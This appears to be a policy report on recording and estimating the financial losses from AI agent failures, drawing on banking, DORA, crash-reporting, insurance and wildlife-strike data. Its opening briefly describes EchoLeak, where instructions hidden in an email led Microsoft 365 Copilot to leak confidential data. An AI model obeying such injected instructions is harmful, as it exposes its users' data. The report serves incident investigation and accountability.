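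Public accounts of an agent's failure often lack the detail needed to explain it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the published advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might show which happened, though it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

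For the lamps, an investigator would need these records:

| Question | Record | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reseller ask for 100? | The original instruction | Reseller, agent's seller |
| Did the web page give the pack size? | A copy of the page from that day | Manufacturer, agent's seller |
| Did that line reach the model? | The model's full input, to compare with the page | Agent's seller, model maker |
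| Did the model use it? | The model's reasoning and output | Model maker, perhaps the agent's seller |
| Was it one order or ten? | Tool calls, error codes and the cart before and after | Agent's seller, manufacturer |
| Had anybody changed the software recently? | Change logs | Agent's seller, model maker |
| What did the surplus cost? | Invoice, credit note and freight bill | Reseller, manufacturer |
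| How much time did people lose? | Timesheets, or an estimate | Reseller, school |

The last two rows aren't in Ezell and colleagues' list, which is meant for finding causes and has no item about money. SAFE's draft would similarly have members preserve evidence mainly about what the agent did.

### How long the logs last

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, so it would not require anybody to log the lamp order. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include the start and end of each use. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant.

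Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's text. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Like most duties for high-risk systems, these duties take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

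A six-month retention period is long enough for some product returns but too short for many legal claims. The duty also covers only logs under a company's control, and a deployer that uses an agent through someone else's website may control almost none.

Even a complete system log can miss the human part of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when the fault lies in how people delegate to a system or oversee it. Suppose an employee of the reseller had approved the order on a screen that read "quantity: 100". A log of the approval alone would make the employee look careless, but a copy of the screen would show that nobody could have spotted the mistake there.

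Outside the high-risk uses, retention depends mostly on company policy. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. An honest mistake with lamps violates no policy, so the transcript would be deleted after 30 days. If the reseller discovered the error from a monthly invoice, the transcript could easily be gone already. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing.

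Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can buy things through a user's account, even if nobody has reported a problem. They also suggest extending the period when an investigation needs the logs. Deployers would then need a quick way to request an extension, because the model maker would otherwise have no reason to suspect that a particular transcript matters.

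### Matching an action to an agent

Somebody also has to establish that the manufacturer's order and the model maker's transcript belong to the same event. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposing that each instance of a system, roughly one chat session, have its own identifier, with information attached such as the system's documentation and past incidents. A web shop that received a strange order could pass the identifier to the company running the agent, which could then find the session.

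Existing credentials don't fully identify agents. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), access tokens and API keys are specific to one service and don't cover dealings between agents, while an internet address may not single out one agent. An identifier could also link helper agents to the agent that created them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers precise enough to distinguish otherwise identical copies, along with a log of every handoff between agents. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, already requires such logging.

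Few developers publicly promise anything similar. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's included explicit measures for tracing a system's outputs or use downstream. NVIDIA's measure is a watermark in generated content, which wouldn't help a web shop when an agent just enters a number in a quantity box.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorised body place a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference code, where the agent will read it, then ask the companies that host models to search their logs for that string within a narrow time window. This method doesn't require agents to identify themselves all the time. Detection was nearly perfect in tests where nobody tried to evade it.

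Their definition of a suitable string includes any long enough piece of text that the agent has read and that is unique within the window. An ordinary order number might therefore work. If the web shop's confirmation page showed one and the agent read it, the model maker could find the right transcript weeks later, even if nobody had planted a code. This would fail if the agent's software had cut the number, if the model ran on the user's own computers, or if the transcript no longer existed.

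Investigators can already trace single incidents by hand, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge, but each incident requires a separate investigation across several organisations. That may be worth doing for the Hugging Face intrusion, but nobody will do it for a loss of €3,700. Small losses made up most of the long-run cost in the first section's example.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Logs of an agent's work can contain customers' names, private messages and passwords. Removing the names offers limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. Chan and colleagues warn that identifiers also carry risks, since the times and details of an agent's activities could reveal its user, and outsiders could track a long-running agent across sites much as cookies track a person. An attacker might also use somebody else's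 identifier and get an innocent user accused, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating identifiers as conclusive evidence.

They answer the privacy objection partly by limiting who sees what, so that a user's identity might be available only to the authorities. They also recommend only limited experiments, mainly for high-stakes uses such as large payments, and would still let agents without an identifier use services. In Chocron and colleagues' scheme, the search runs inside the model maker's own systems, and the body that requested it sees nothing from unrelated sessions. These safeguards work well for a single search but do less to reduce the risk of keeping everyone's transcripts for longer. A short default retention period with a quick way to extend it seems better than storing everything for years.

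Companies have a different worry about sharing prompts, surrounding software and change logs: competitors would like to see this material, and a customer's lawyer could use it. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine the system on the company's premises, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. GovAI's recommendation that rules specify which data developers must preserve would also help, because a company can keep evidence without publishing it.

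For a routine failure like the lamp order, a category for the cause is enough. But the agent's seller could be tempted to blame the customer when choosing the category, so someone independent would have to check a random sample of entries against the logs.

### A minimal record

In Sidhu and colleagues' template, the body that receives a first report assigns it a number, which is included in follow-up reports. The same number could link reports from different companies. The template also counts affected people who don't use the system, separately from users, so the record would include the school's caretaker.

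| Field | Who fills it in | The lamp order |
|---|---|---|
| Incident number and a shared reference | The register, then whoever reports first | The web shop's order number and the time of the order |
| Dates of the failure, its discovery and the latest update | Reseller | Discovered on delivery, updated after the refund |
| Who or what noticed it | Reseller | The school |
| What happened | Reseller | The agent bought 1,000 lamps instead of 100 |
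| What the agent could do without approval | Reseller | Spend up to €25,000 |
| Agent and model, with versions | Agent's seller | Exact version numbers |
| Cause: error, misuse, attack, or an aim nobody gave the agent | Agent's seller, using the model maker's transcript if needed | Error, from a system factor |
| Loss after refunds, marked known, estimated or unknown | Each party that paid | €3,300 known, €400 estimated |
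| Who bore it | Each party that paid | Reseller €3,600, school €100 |
| Harm to people: number affected and severity | Reseller, or the people affected | None |
| Who holds the logs, and until when | Agent's seller and model maker | Both, for 30 days unless someone extends the period |

The record has no field for exposure because exposure has to come from regular totals of runs (see the first section). An analyst could use the version and permission fields to match each loss to the right total.

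The reseller should open the record, since it learns of the loss early and knows which agent it used. The first entry could take a few minutes and would trigger the request to keep the logs. If the agent's seller never replied, the cause would stay "unknown", but the €3,700 loss would still count towards the total.

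## Which reporting systems in other fields produce figures in money?

Bank loss records and insurance claims produce the best figures in money. Large banks have to record nearly every operational loss of €20,000 or more, such as losses from human error, failed processes, system faults or fraud. Insurers know what they have paid on each claim. The EU also makes financial firms report the cost of serious technology incidents, but in the first year firms reported a cost of zero or nearly zero for half of them. The closest existing regime for autonomous systems, the American order on automated vehicle crashes, produces much better data on injuries than on financial losses.

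| System | Who reports | Threshold | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loss records under the Basel rules | Large banks | €20,000, or €100,000 if the national supervisor prefers | Supervisors; the public gets yearly totals |
| DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Harm to a critical service, plus either an intrusion that loses data or two other thresholds, one of which is a cost above €100,000 | Supervisors; the public gets a yearly summary |
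| US crash-reporting order | Companies that make or run automated vehicles | A serious outcome such as a death, or $1,000 of damage for some minor crashes | The regulator, and anyone who downloads the data |
| Insurance claims | Policyholders | The deductible, which is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays | The insurer |

### What a bank writes down

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, an international standard that each country adapts, requires banks above a certain size to keep ten years of loss records. For each event, the bank separately records the gross loss, any insurance payout and any other money it recovered. A recovery counts only once the bank has received the money. The bank also records when the event happened, when it discovered the event and when the loss entered its accounts. The larger the loss, the more detail it gives about the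 cause.

The threshold applies to an event's total cost, even if it is spread over several years. In one of the Committee's examples, a bank has to include an event that costs €16,000 in 2012 and €7,000 in 2013, because the total is €23,000. Banks also update their estimates. If a bank sets aside €1 million for a lawsuit and settles a year later for €1.2 million, it adds the extra €200,000 in the second year. Company postmortems have no routine for updating losses, which is how PocketOS's "three months of data" stayed in some accounts after the data had been recovered.

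The gross loss includes repairs, legal fees and outside advisers, but excludes upgrades made after the event. The faster support that Grigorev bought to recover his course platform would probably count while it helped with the recovery. If he kept it afterwards, the further cost would be excluded as an upgrade.

Banks also have to group losses with a common root cause into one event. If a data breach leads to fraud against thousands of customers, the refunds count as a single loss, however small each one was. The draft guidance on Article 73 of the EU AI Act leaves open whether incidents with a common cause should be grouped this way.

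### Does a bank have a reason to be accurate?

Under the Basel formula, a bank's past losses affect how much capital it must hold against future ones:

capital = size component × loss multiplier

loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ size component)^0.8)

The size component depends mainly on the bank's income and expenses, and the loss component is 15 times its average yearly loss over ten years. For example, a hypothetical bank with a size component of €270 million and average losses of €18 million a year would also have a loss component of €270 million, so its multiplier would be 1 and it would hold €270 million in capital. If its average losses doubled, the multiplier would rise to about 1.24 and the capital to about €335 million.

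This gives a bank a reason to leave losses out, since each missing loss lowers its capital requirement. To counter this, the Basel Committee requires auditors to review the records regularly and banks to be able to prove their recoveries to their supervisors. If a bank's data isn't good enough, the supervisor can ignore it and set a multiplier above 1. Without that power, a bank with heavy losses could lower its capital requirement by keeping bad records.

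The EU has removed the link between a bank's past losses and its required capital by fixing the multiplier at 1, according to the European Banking Authority's *Final report on the mandates in the operational risk loss group* (2025). Larger European banks still have to keep the records. Hiding a loss no longer lowers their capital requirement, which is good for the data, but careful record-keeping doesn't lower it either. The losses still pass through the bank's accounts, where auditors look for missing money anyway.

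### Where an agent's mistake would go

A European bank would record an AI agent's mistake if it cost enough, but would have no standard way to record that an agent made it. The EU's new list of loss categories took effect on 23 September 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026). It has seven event types, divided into 26 categories, and a set of flags for themes that span categories.

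Suppose, as in the Article 73 section, that a bank's agent sends €2 million to the wrong recipient. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), this would be a processing failure, the category that also covers a trader's typing errors. The regulation names AI only in the category for faulty models. Banks can also apply a "model risk" flag, but the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) forbids it for processing and system failures. A bank may use the flag for poor data management, which could include a deleted database. A search for the flag would therefore find some of the deletions but none of the wrong payments.

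The European Banking Authority considered a separate field for causes but left it out because it judged that the categories and flags already gave enough detail. They don't give enough detail for agent failures. The final list has a flag for greenwashing but none for AI, although experts quoted in *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, thought the flags would let banks track AI risks. Adding an AI flag would be easy, and the Basel Committee has already suggested flagging losses related to climate change.

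Banks also leave out any loss that they fully recover within five working days. If the recipient returned the €2 million on the fourth day, the bank would record nothing, but if the recipient returned only €1.9 million, the bank would record a loss of €100,000. This rule makes sense for calculating capital, but it excludes events needed to measure how often agents send large sums to the wrong place.

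### Pooling losses through ORX

A single company has too few large losses to estimate how often they happen. In the first section's invented example, a company has a $2 million loss about once every two years. If 79 companies of that size pooled their records, they would see about 40 such losses a year.

Banks pool their loss data through ORX, an association owned by its member firms, which has collected it anonymously for over 20 years. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion. The average is roughly €520,000 an event, though a few very large losses probably account for much of the total. Yearly totals vary widely. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* gives one year's total as €13.8 billion, against an average of €23.8 billion over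 the previous five years.

In 2025, total losses were the lowest in five years, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. Agents may have contributed to the increase, or a few bad outages may fully explain it. ORX's members can't easily tell which, because the ORX flags cover climate, cyber, resilience and third-party risks but not AI. A bank that bought its agent from a supplier might use the third-party flag, which would mix the agent's losses with those from every other supplier.

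ORX members get the full report free, while other readers get a summary or pay. The *Annual Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Report* (2024) cost non-members £1,500 and expressed losses as a share of the banks' income, a rough measure of exposure. For agents, income would be a poor substitute for the number of runs, because two banks with the same income may use agents to very different extents.

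### DORA: the right fields, filled in badly

DORA asks for the costs that agent postmortems leave out. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) lists eight kinds:

- stolen funds or assets
- replacement of software, hardware or infrastructure
- staff costs, including overtime
- penalties for broken contracts
- compensation to customers
- lost revenue
- communication
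- lawyers, forensic experts and other advisers

A firm adds up these costs before deducting recoveries, and estimates any it can't measure. It sends a first notice within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller report within another 72 hours, and a final report with the costs up to a month later. This schedule gives the firm time to get past the initial panic and is still fast enough for a technology that changes every few months.

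Firms have to report only major incidents. To count as major, an incident must affect a critical service, such as one that the firm needs a licence to offer, and must either pass two further thresholds or involve an intrusion that loses data. One threshold is a cost above €100,000, according to *Incident classification*, an online guide to the rules. Others include downtime of more than two hours and harm to over 10% of a service's clients. Media coverage is enough to pass the threshold for reputation, so it can determine whether a firm has to report.

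A bank would probably have to report an outage caused by an AI agent. If a coding agent took down the bank's mobile app for an afternoon, the incident would easily pass the thresholds for downtime and clients affected. The bank probably wouldn't have to report the €2 million sent to the wrong recipient if the agent was paying the bank's own invoices, because that is unlikely to be a critical service. If the agent was moving customers' money, the service would be critical and the cost would pass one threshold, but the incident would still need to pass another. Smaller failures can become reportable together, because a firm must combine incidents that happen at least twice in six months with the same apparent cause.

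In practice, firms mostly report outages. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), which covers DORA's first year, found that downtime and the number of clients or transactions affected were the main reasons for classifying an incident as major. An expensive mistake that doesn't interrupt service is much less likely to be in the data. The form also has no category for AI, so firms would probably record an outage caused by an agent as a system failure, as they did with half of the 3,383 incidents.

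The cost figures are poor. Almost 40% of the incidents were reported with a cost of zero, around 10% with a cost below €1,000, and another 15% with the cost field left blank. The European Supervisory Authorities publish no total, but conclude that the monetary impact seems to have been very limited. That is hard to believe, since each incident was serious enough to count as major and somebody must have spent hours fixing it. The authorities partly concede this in a footnote, where they explain that staff time counts as a cost and that the zeros may be reporting errors.

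The recoveries field was worse. About a third of the entries were unusable, and some firms had entered a date instead of an amount. Only about 3% of incidents had a recovery above zero.

The incident count can also overstate the number of separate faults, because every affected firm files its own report and one fault at a shared supplier can produce dozens of "incidents". The authorities left out about 15% of the incidents notified in 2025 because no final report had arrived by early February 2026. If complicated incidents take longer to close, expensive ones may be overrepresented among those left out.

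The automatic checks that the authorities are introducing in 2026 will catch a date entered in a money field, but not a zero entered in place of a real cost. That error is easier to catch in Basel's records, because a loss in the accounts has to match money that left the bank. An hour of an engineer's time isn't recorded as a loss in this way, so someone has to ask for that figure.

DORA also provides for yearly cost totals. Under the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Guidelines on the estimation of aggregated annual costs and losses* (2024), firms add up their gross costs and recoveries for a calendar or accounting year. But a firm reports the total only if its supervisor asks for it, and the smallest firms are exempt, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint Guidelines on estimation of aggregated annual costs and losses*. A supervisor could ask in the same request for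 the costs caused by AI agents, though firms that hadn't marked those incidents would struggle to answer.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving. A crash counts if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the outcome was serious enough, such as a death, an airbag going off, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

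Under the 30-second rule, a company must still report a crash if the software handed control back to the driver just before the impact. A similar rule would suit agents well. It could cover damage that appears after a person has stopped the agent or taken over its task, though the period would need to be much longer, because a wrong order may take weeks to arrive.

NHTSA changed the order in 2025, with effect from 16 June, and described the changes in a later notice. The NHTSA notice presents them as streamlining:

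- Companies report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly.
- Some minor crashes only count above a threshold for property damage.
- Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information.
- A company with nothing new to add doesn't have to send scheduled updates.
- A company with no crashes in a month doesn't have to send a report for that month.

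NHTSA's crash reporting rules for automated vehicles include a $1,000 damage threshold. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, gives the example of another car bumping into an automated one. If the damage is below $1,000 and nothing more serious happens, the company no longer has to report it. The threshold is low, so it saves some work and loses little data. But an analyst who knows only that damage passed $1,000 can't tell whether it was $1,100 or $90,000.

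The rule on duplicates is also sensible. It would work for the order of 1,000 lamps, where the agent's seller knew the cause and the reseller knew the cost, so both would report. Someone would then have to match the two reports. NHTSA warns that some of its charts add up to more than the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash with different values.

Dropping the empty monthly reports was a mistake, at least for anyone who wants to measure rates. Before the change, a company that filed nothing had broken the rule. Now it may have broken the rule or had no crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) supports keeping the order but says the new version doesn't meaningfully address underreporting. An agent provider could send empty reports automatically and include the number of runs that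 month.

The order's largest gap is that it doesn't require companies to report mileage. Some publish it anyway, but a regulator shouldn't depend on that, because companies with high incident rates have the least reason to publish it.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are more reliable than most reports because the policyholder and the insurer have to agree on a sum. The policyholder wants more money and the insurer wants to pay less, so both produce evidence. Insurers also revise their estimates as a claim develops, and they usually know something about exposure because they needed it to set the premium.

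A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, used insurance claims to compare Waymo's vehicles with human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Based on Swiss Re's records, human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. For property damage, that is about 0.4 claims per million miles instead of 3.1. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, and two injury claims are too few for a precise rate. The study compares the number of claims, not the sums paid. The crash order's reports can't support even this comparison without mileage.

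No comparable reporting system appears to exist for AI agents. Insurers have published plans, standards and surveys, but no record of claims on agents that gives both the amounts and the number of runs. Insurers have a commercial interest in making agent failures sound expensive and in keeping their claims data from competitors.

Surveys are a weak substitute. Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) describes one in which one in five insurance respondents said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. A broker with 500 clients would answer yes if only one had a loss, so this figure isn't a loss rate. Insurance fully covered just over half of the reported losses. Intelligent Insurer's *Professional indemnity faces biggest impact from AI loss event, say underwriters* (2026) reports what underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance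 market, expect to happen rather than actual claims.

Some respondents in the Business Insurance survey said existing policies were written for a "pre-AI world". This affects the data as well as the payouts. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the policyholder might have a better chance of being paid by describing a database deleted by an AI agent as an ordinary system failure. The insurer would then record the correct amount but attribute the loss to the wrong cause.

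Claims also leave out small losses. With a $10,000 deductible, an insurer wouldn't hear about any of the 40 losses of $5,000 in the month described in the first section. It would see nearly all of the $2 million loss, if the policy covered it.

### What would work for agents

The rules on gross losses, recoveries and later corrections would apply to agents almost unchanged, as would standard categories once they include one for the agent and its version. Organizations don't need a bank's accounting department to report figures in money, since even aviation's database of bird strikes collects repair costs.

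The €20,000 threshold is too high. All 40 small losses in the invented month would fall below it, and they make up about 70% of the long-run cost. Grouping by root cause would help if one fault had caused them all, because they total $200,000. But that only works within one company. If the losses hit 40 different businesses, each would have a single $5,000 loss and nothing to report. Only the agent's seller, or an insurer that covered many of the seller's customers, could add them up.

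Ten years of loss history would be nearly useless for AI agents, since last year's model may no longer be in use. Banks can ask to exclude losses that no longer reflect their business, but the Basel Committee wants this to be rare. Such exclusions would be routine for agents. Pooling incidents across companies is a better way to get enough cases than waiting for years.

Loss figures are harder to get from small companies. Banks already have accountants, auditors and supervisors, but a small car rental firm that loses a Saturday's bookings has none to spare. It would probably record the loss if it could make a claim, which is a good argument for getting the figures through insurers. A large company that insures itself could keep bank-style records instead.

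Figures based on financial losses would still omit harms that have no price. A bank records discrimination as a loss when it pays a settlement. If an agent unfairly rejects 200 applicants and none of them finds out, the bank records no loss. The bank's books also omit losses its customers never recovered. Reports under DORA are a little better because they include the number of clients affected, and reports under the crash order include whether people were hurt. For agent failures, someone other than the company's accountants would have to look for the people affected.

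| Test | Bank records and ORX | DORA | Crash order | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Good: gross loss and recoveries in money | Poor so far: good fields, but many blanks and doubtful zeros | Poor: better on injuries than on money | Good: sums that both sides have checked |
| Bearer | Partial: only what the bank paid | Partial: the firm's costs and the number of clients affected | Partial: who was hurt, not who paid | Good for the insured part |
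| Cause | Partial: standard categories, none for agents | Partial: broad causes, none for AI | Partial: shows that automation was in use | Partial: enough to settle the claim |
| Exposure | Partial: income as a rough proxy | Poor: only the number of firms | None: no mileage | Good if the insurer collects it |
| Coverage | Good above the threshold, apart from quick recoveries | Partial: public rules, but late and missing reports | Partial: public rules, unknown reporting fraction | Partial: only insured losses above the deductible |
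| Access | Partial: yearly totals for the public, details for members and supervisors | Partial: a yearly summary | Good: free download | Poor: private unless the insurer publishes |

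## How much goes unreported, and can the figures be corrected?

Nobody can yet correct the figures for AI agents, although correction methods work tolerably well in aviation. A register's total can fall short of the true loss because some events cost less than the reporting threshold, others qualify but go unreported, and others are reported without a loss figure, as happened in DORA's first year.

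Each gap needs its own remedy. Small events can be sampled, unreported events can be looked for in a second source that might have recorded them, and blank fields can be estimated from the reports that have figures. Most of these remedies have been tried in aviation, on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, nearly all of which involve birds.

### Which strikes does the 91% cover?

The FAA received 22,372 wildlife-strike reports for 2024. Reporting is mostly voluntary and there is no damage threshold, so the database can include a sparrow strike that left only a smear. Only 4% of the 2024 reports mentioned damage.

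Wei and Heim cite a 2015 estimate by the biologist Richard Dolbeer that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. According to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025), that figure covers only commercial transport aircraft at airports certificated for passenger service, from 2009 to 2013. The share was 47% for all civil aircraft at those airports, including private and business planes. AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* (2015) gives only the 47% figure when it describes the same study. Reporting is lower still at smaller airfields.

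The choice greatly affects the corrected count. Dividing a count by 0.91 raises it by about 10%, while dividing by 0.47 more than doubles it.

Unreported wildlife strikes can't be counted directly, so the share that gets reported has to be estimated by comparing airports. Dolbeer (2009), in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, used 27 airports with well-established wildlife programmes as a benchmark for 2004 to 2008. The benchmark airports reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings, compared with 6.50 at other passenger airports in the same 19 states and 7.11 at those in the remaining states. The traffic-weighted average across all three groups was 11.29. If strikes occurred at the same rate at every airport as in the benchmark group, 11.29 ÷ 29.23, or 39%, were reported to the FAA.

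The estimate's weak point is its assumption that strikes are equally common at all airports. An airport may have hired a wildlife biologist because it has a lot of birds. Damaging strikes, which are harder to overlook, were 3.6 times as common at the benchmark airports as at the others in the same states. If that difference entirely reflected actual strikes rather than reporting, and applied to all strikes everywhere else, the reporting share would be about 92% instead of 39%. This is an extreme assumption, since airports miss some damaging strikes too, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the benchmark.

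Other evidence suggests that many strikes went unreported, at least in earlier years. In the mid-1990s, researchers obtained independent strike records from one airport in New York and one in Hawaii, and found that less than 20% of the strikes had been reported to the FAA. A later analysis of 14 sets of records kept by three airlines and three airports, mostly from the 1990s, also put the share reported at about 20%. This method would suit agents well. A researcher with access to a few companies' internal incident logs could check how many of the entries also appear in a public register.

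Agent reporting would probably start closer to that 20% than to 91%. Airport staff filed 63% of the 2024 strike reports and pilots 18%, and few people blame either group when a plane hits a bird. Engineers have more reason not to report an agent's failure. Reporting also varies widely among airlines. Dolbeer found rates from 6.31 to 59.82 reported strikes per 100,000 movements among the 13 largest carriers. If companies were ranked by reported agent failures, the one that reports most openly could easily come last.

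Better reporting can also make a danger seem to be growing. Strike reports per 100,000 movements at passenger airports more than tripled between 2000 and 2024, from 12.70 to 41.29, but the rate for damaging strikes rose only from 1.40 to 1.46. The average weight of reported birds also fell by 64%. The FAA concludes that people are now documenting small birds that they used to ignore. The people running an agent register could make the same check by tracking one kind of failure that is hard to overlook, such as the permanent loss of a live database, alongside the total count.

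### From 149 repair bills to $473 million

Missing costs are a bigger problem for the wildlife strike database than missing strikes. The FAA received reports of an estimated 93% of damaging strikes on commercial aircraft at passenger airports, but only a quarter of all damage reports since 1990 include a repair cost. In 2024, 149 of 823 damage reports included one.

The FAA estimates the missing costs from the average of the reported ones. Those 149 repairs cost an average of $212,327 each, and 2,106 reports described some adverse effect, such as damage, an aborted take-off or time out of service. Multiplying the average by the number of these reports gives $447 million. The same calculation for other costs, such as lost revenue and hotel rooms for stranded passengers, adds $26 million, for a total of $473 million.

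The method assumes that strikes without a cost figure were as expensive as strikes with one. That is doubtful, because fewer than half of the 2,106 reports mentioned damage. A crew that aborts a take-off and finds nothing wrong, for example, has no repair bill. The estimate changes enormously depending on which strikes the average cost is applied to.

| Method for 2024 repair costs | Result |
|---|---|
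| Add up the 149 reported bills | $32 million |
| Apply their average to the 823 damage reports | $175 million |
| Apply it to all 2,106 adverse reports, as the FAA does | $447 million |
| The same, but without one $8 million repair | $336 million |

The $8 million repair was an engine replacement on an Airbus that hit an osprey in April 2024. If the bill is among the 149, that one strike accounts for $111 million of the national estimate.

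The FAA acknowledges that its projections may be at the high end, because a few large bills pull up the average. It also cites a rival estimate by Altringer and colleagues, who applied machine learning to the same cost data and arrived at a minimum of $54.3 million a year for 1990 to 2018. The FAA's own yearly projections for that period average about $238 million. (Its published average for 1990 to 2024 is $248 million, but the total behind it appears to leave out 2024. Including that year would make it about $261 million.)

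Other errors make the projection too low. It assumes that every adverse strike was reported, and some people file before a mechanic has finished checking for damage. The figures also leave out inspections after harmless strikes. Altringer estimates that delays to later flights cost commercial aviation at least another $46.3 million in 2024. Like the PocketOS customers who lost a Saturday, the people who bear the cost of those delays never see the form.

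Zeros need as much care as blanks, because a zero may also mean that the loss is unknown. Suppose 100 invented incidents, in roughly DORA's proportions, include 40 zeros, 15 blanks and 45 costs that average €50,000. The reported total is €2.25 million. Filling the blanks with the average of the other 85 raises it to about €2.65 million. If the zeros also mean "unknown", and all the unknown losses average €50,000 too, the total is €5 million. Marking each loss as known, estimated or unknown, as in the minimal record for the lamp order, would remove most of this ambiguity.

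### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many events nobody recorded. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With incidents, two lists take the place of the two catches.

Suppose one source lists 40 agent failures, another lists 30, and 12 appear in both. The second source caught 12 of the first source's 40, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all failures, its 30 entries are 30% of the total:

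estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated total of 100 means about 42 are on neither. Because the lists share only 12 failures, chance alone could put the total anywhere from roughly 65 to 130.

The calculation works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists compiled from the same news coverage are not independent. Suppose there are 100 failures, only 50 make the news, and both lists draw on news reports. The first list has 40 of the 50 and the second has 30. If inclusion on one list is independent of inclusion on the other among those 50, about 24 failures will appear on both, and the estimate will be 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. That is a good estimate of how many failures made the news, but it is half the true total, and the large overlap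 makes the lists look more complete than they are.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on the press, so comparing them would probably underestimate how many incidents go unreported. The MIT tracker would be useless as a second list because it only classifies entries from the AI Incident Database.

Poor matching instead makes the estimate too high. If an analyst fails to recognise 4 of the 12 shared failures because one list omits the company's name, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. Matching is also difficult when one list has a single entry for a fault that affected 50 businesses and the other has 50 entries. A shared reference number, as in the lamp order, would make matching easier but wouldn't make the lists independent.

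Two sources make a better pair when failures reach them in different ways. In an emergency-room study that Wei and Heim cite, healthcare workers helped find the most new incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers helped too. For agents, one list could come from a search of the seller's logs and the other from customers' refund requests. These lists would not be fully independent, because a very expensive failure is likely to be on both. Doing the calculation separately for small and large losses would reduce that problem.

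Dolbeer made a similar comparison using records from an aircraft engine manufacturer. The FAA's database included 128 of the 299 cases of birds going into engines that the manufacturer recorded from 1990 to 1994, or 43%. For 2004 to 2008, it included 247 of 297, or 83%. This is good evidence that reporting improved. But a bird going into an engine gets far more attention than one hitting a wing, so 83% is probably too high for bird strikes in general.

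### Why a few large losses upset the average

Even complete reports can give an unstable average when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a small number of events cost far more than the rest. The FAA's projected cost of wildlife strikes rose from $135 million in 2018 to $419 million in 2021, although the number of adverse strikes fell from 1,580 to 1,403. The projection rose mainly because the average repair bill increased from $75,703 to $279,853. Each average was based on fewer than 170 bills, so a few ruined engines could have caused the increase.

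The jump from 2008 to 2009 was even larger, from $149 million to $585 million. In January 2009, a US Airways Airbus hit geese and landed in the Hudson River, and it was damaged beyond repair. That one aircraft may explain much of the increase.

The median, the middle value when the losses are sorted by size, is much steadier, but you can't calculate a total from it. In the first section's invented example, the median loss is $5,000 every month, whether or not the month includes a $2 million loss.

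A reporting threshold makes the average less accurate. Over two years, the example has 960 losses of $5,000 and one of $2 million, a total of $6.8 million and an average of about $7,100. A register with the €20,000 threshold that banks use would contain only the large loss and show an average of $2 million, about 280 times too high. Multiplying that average by all 961 failures, as the FAA does with its average repair bill, would give an estimate of $1.9 billion.

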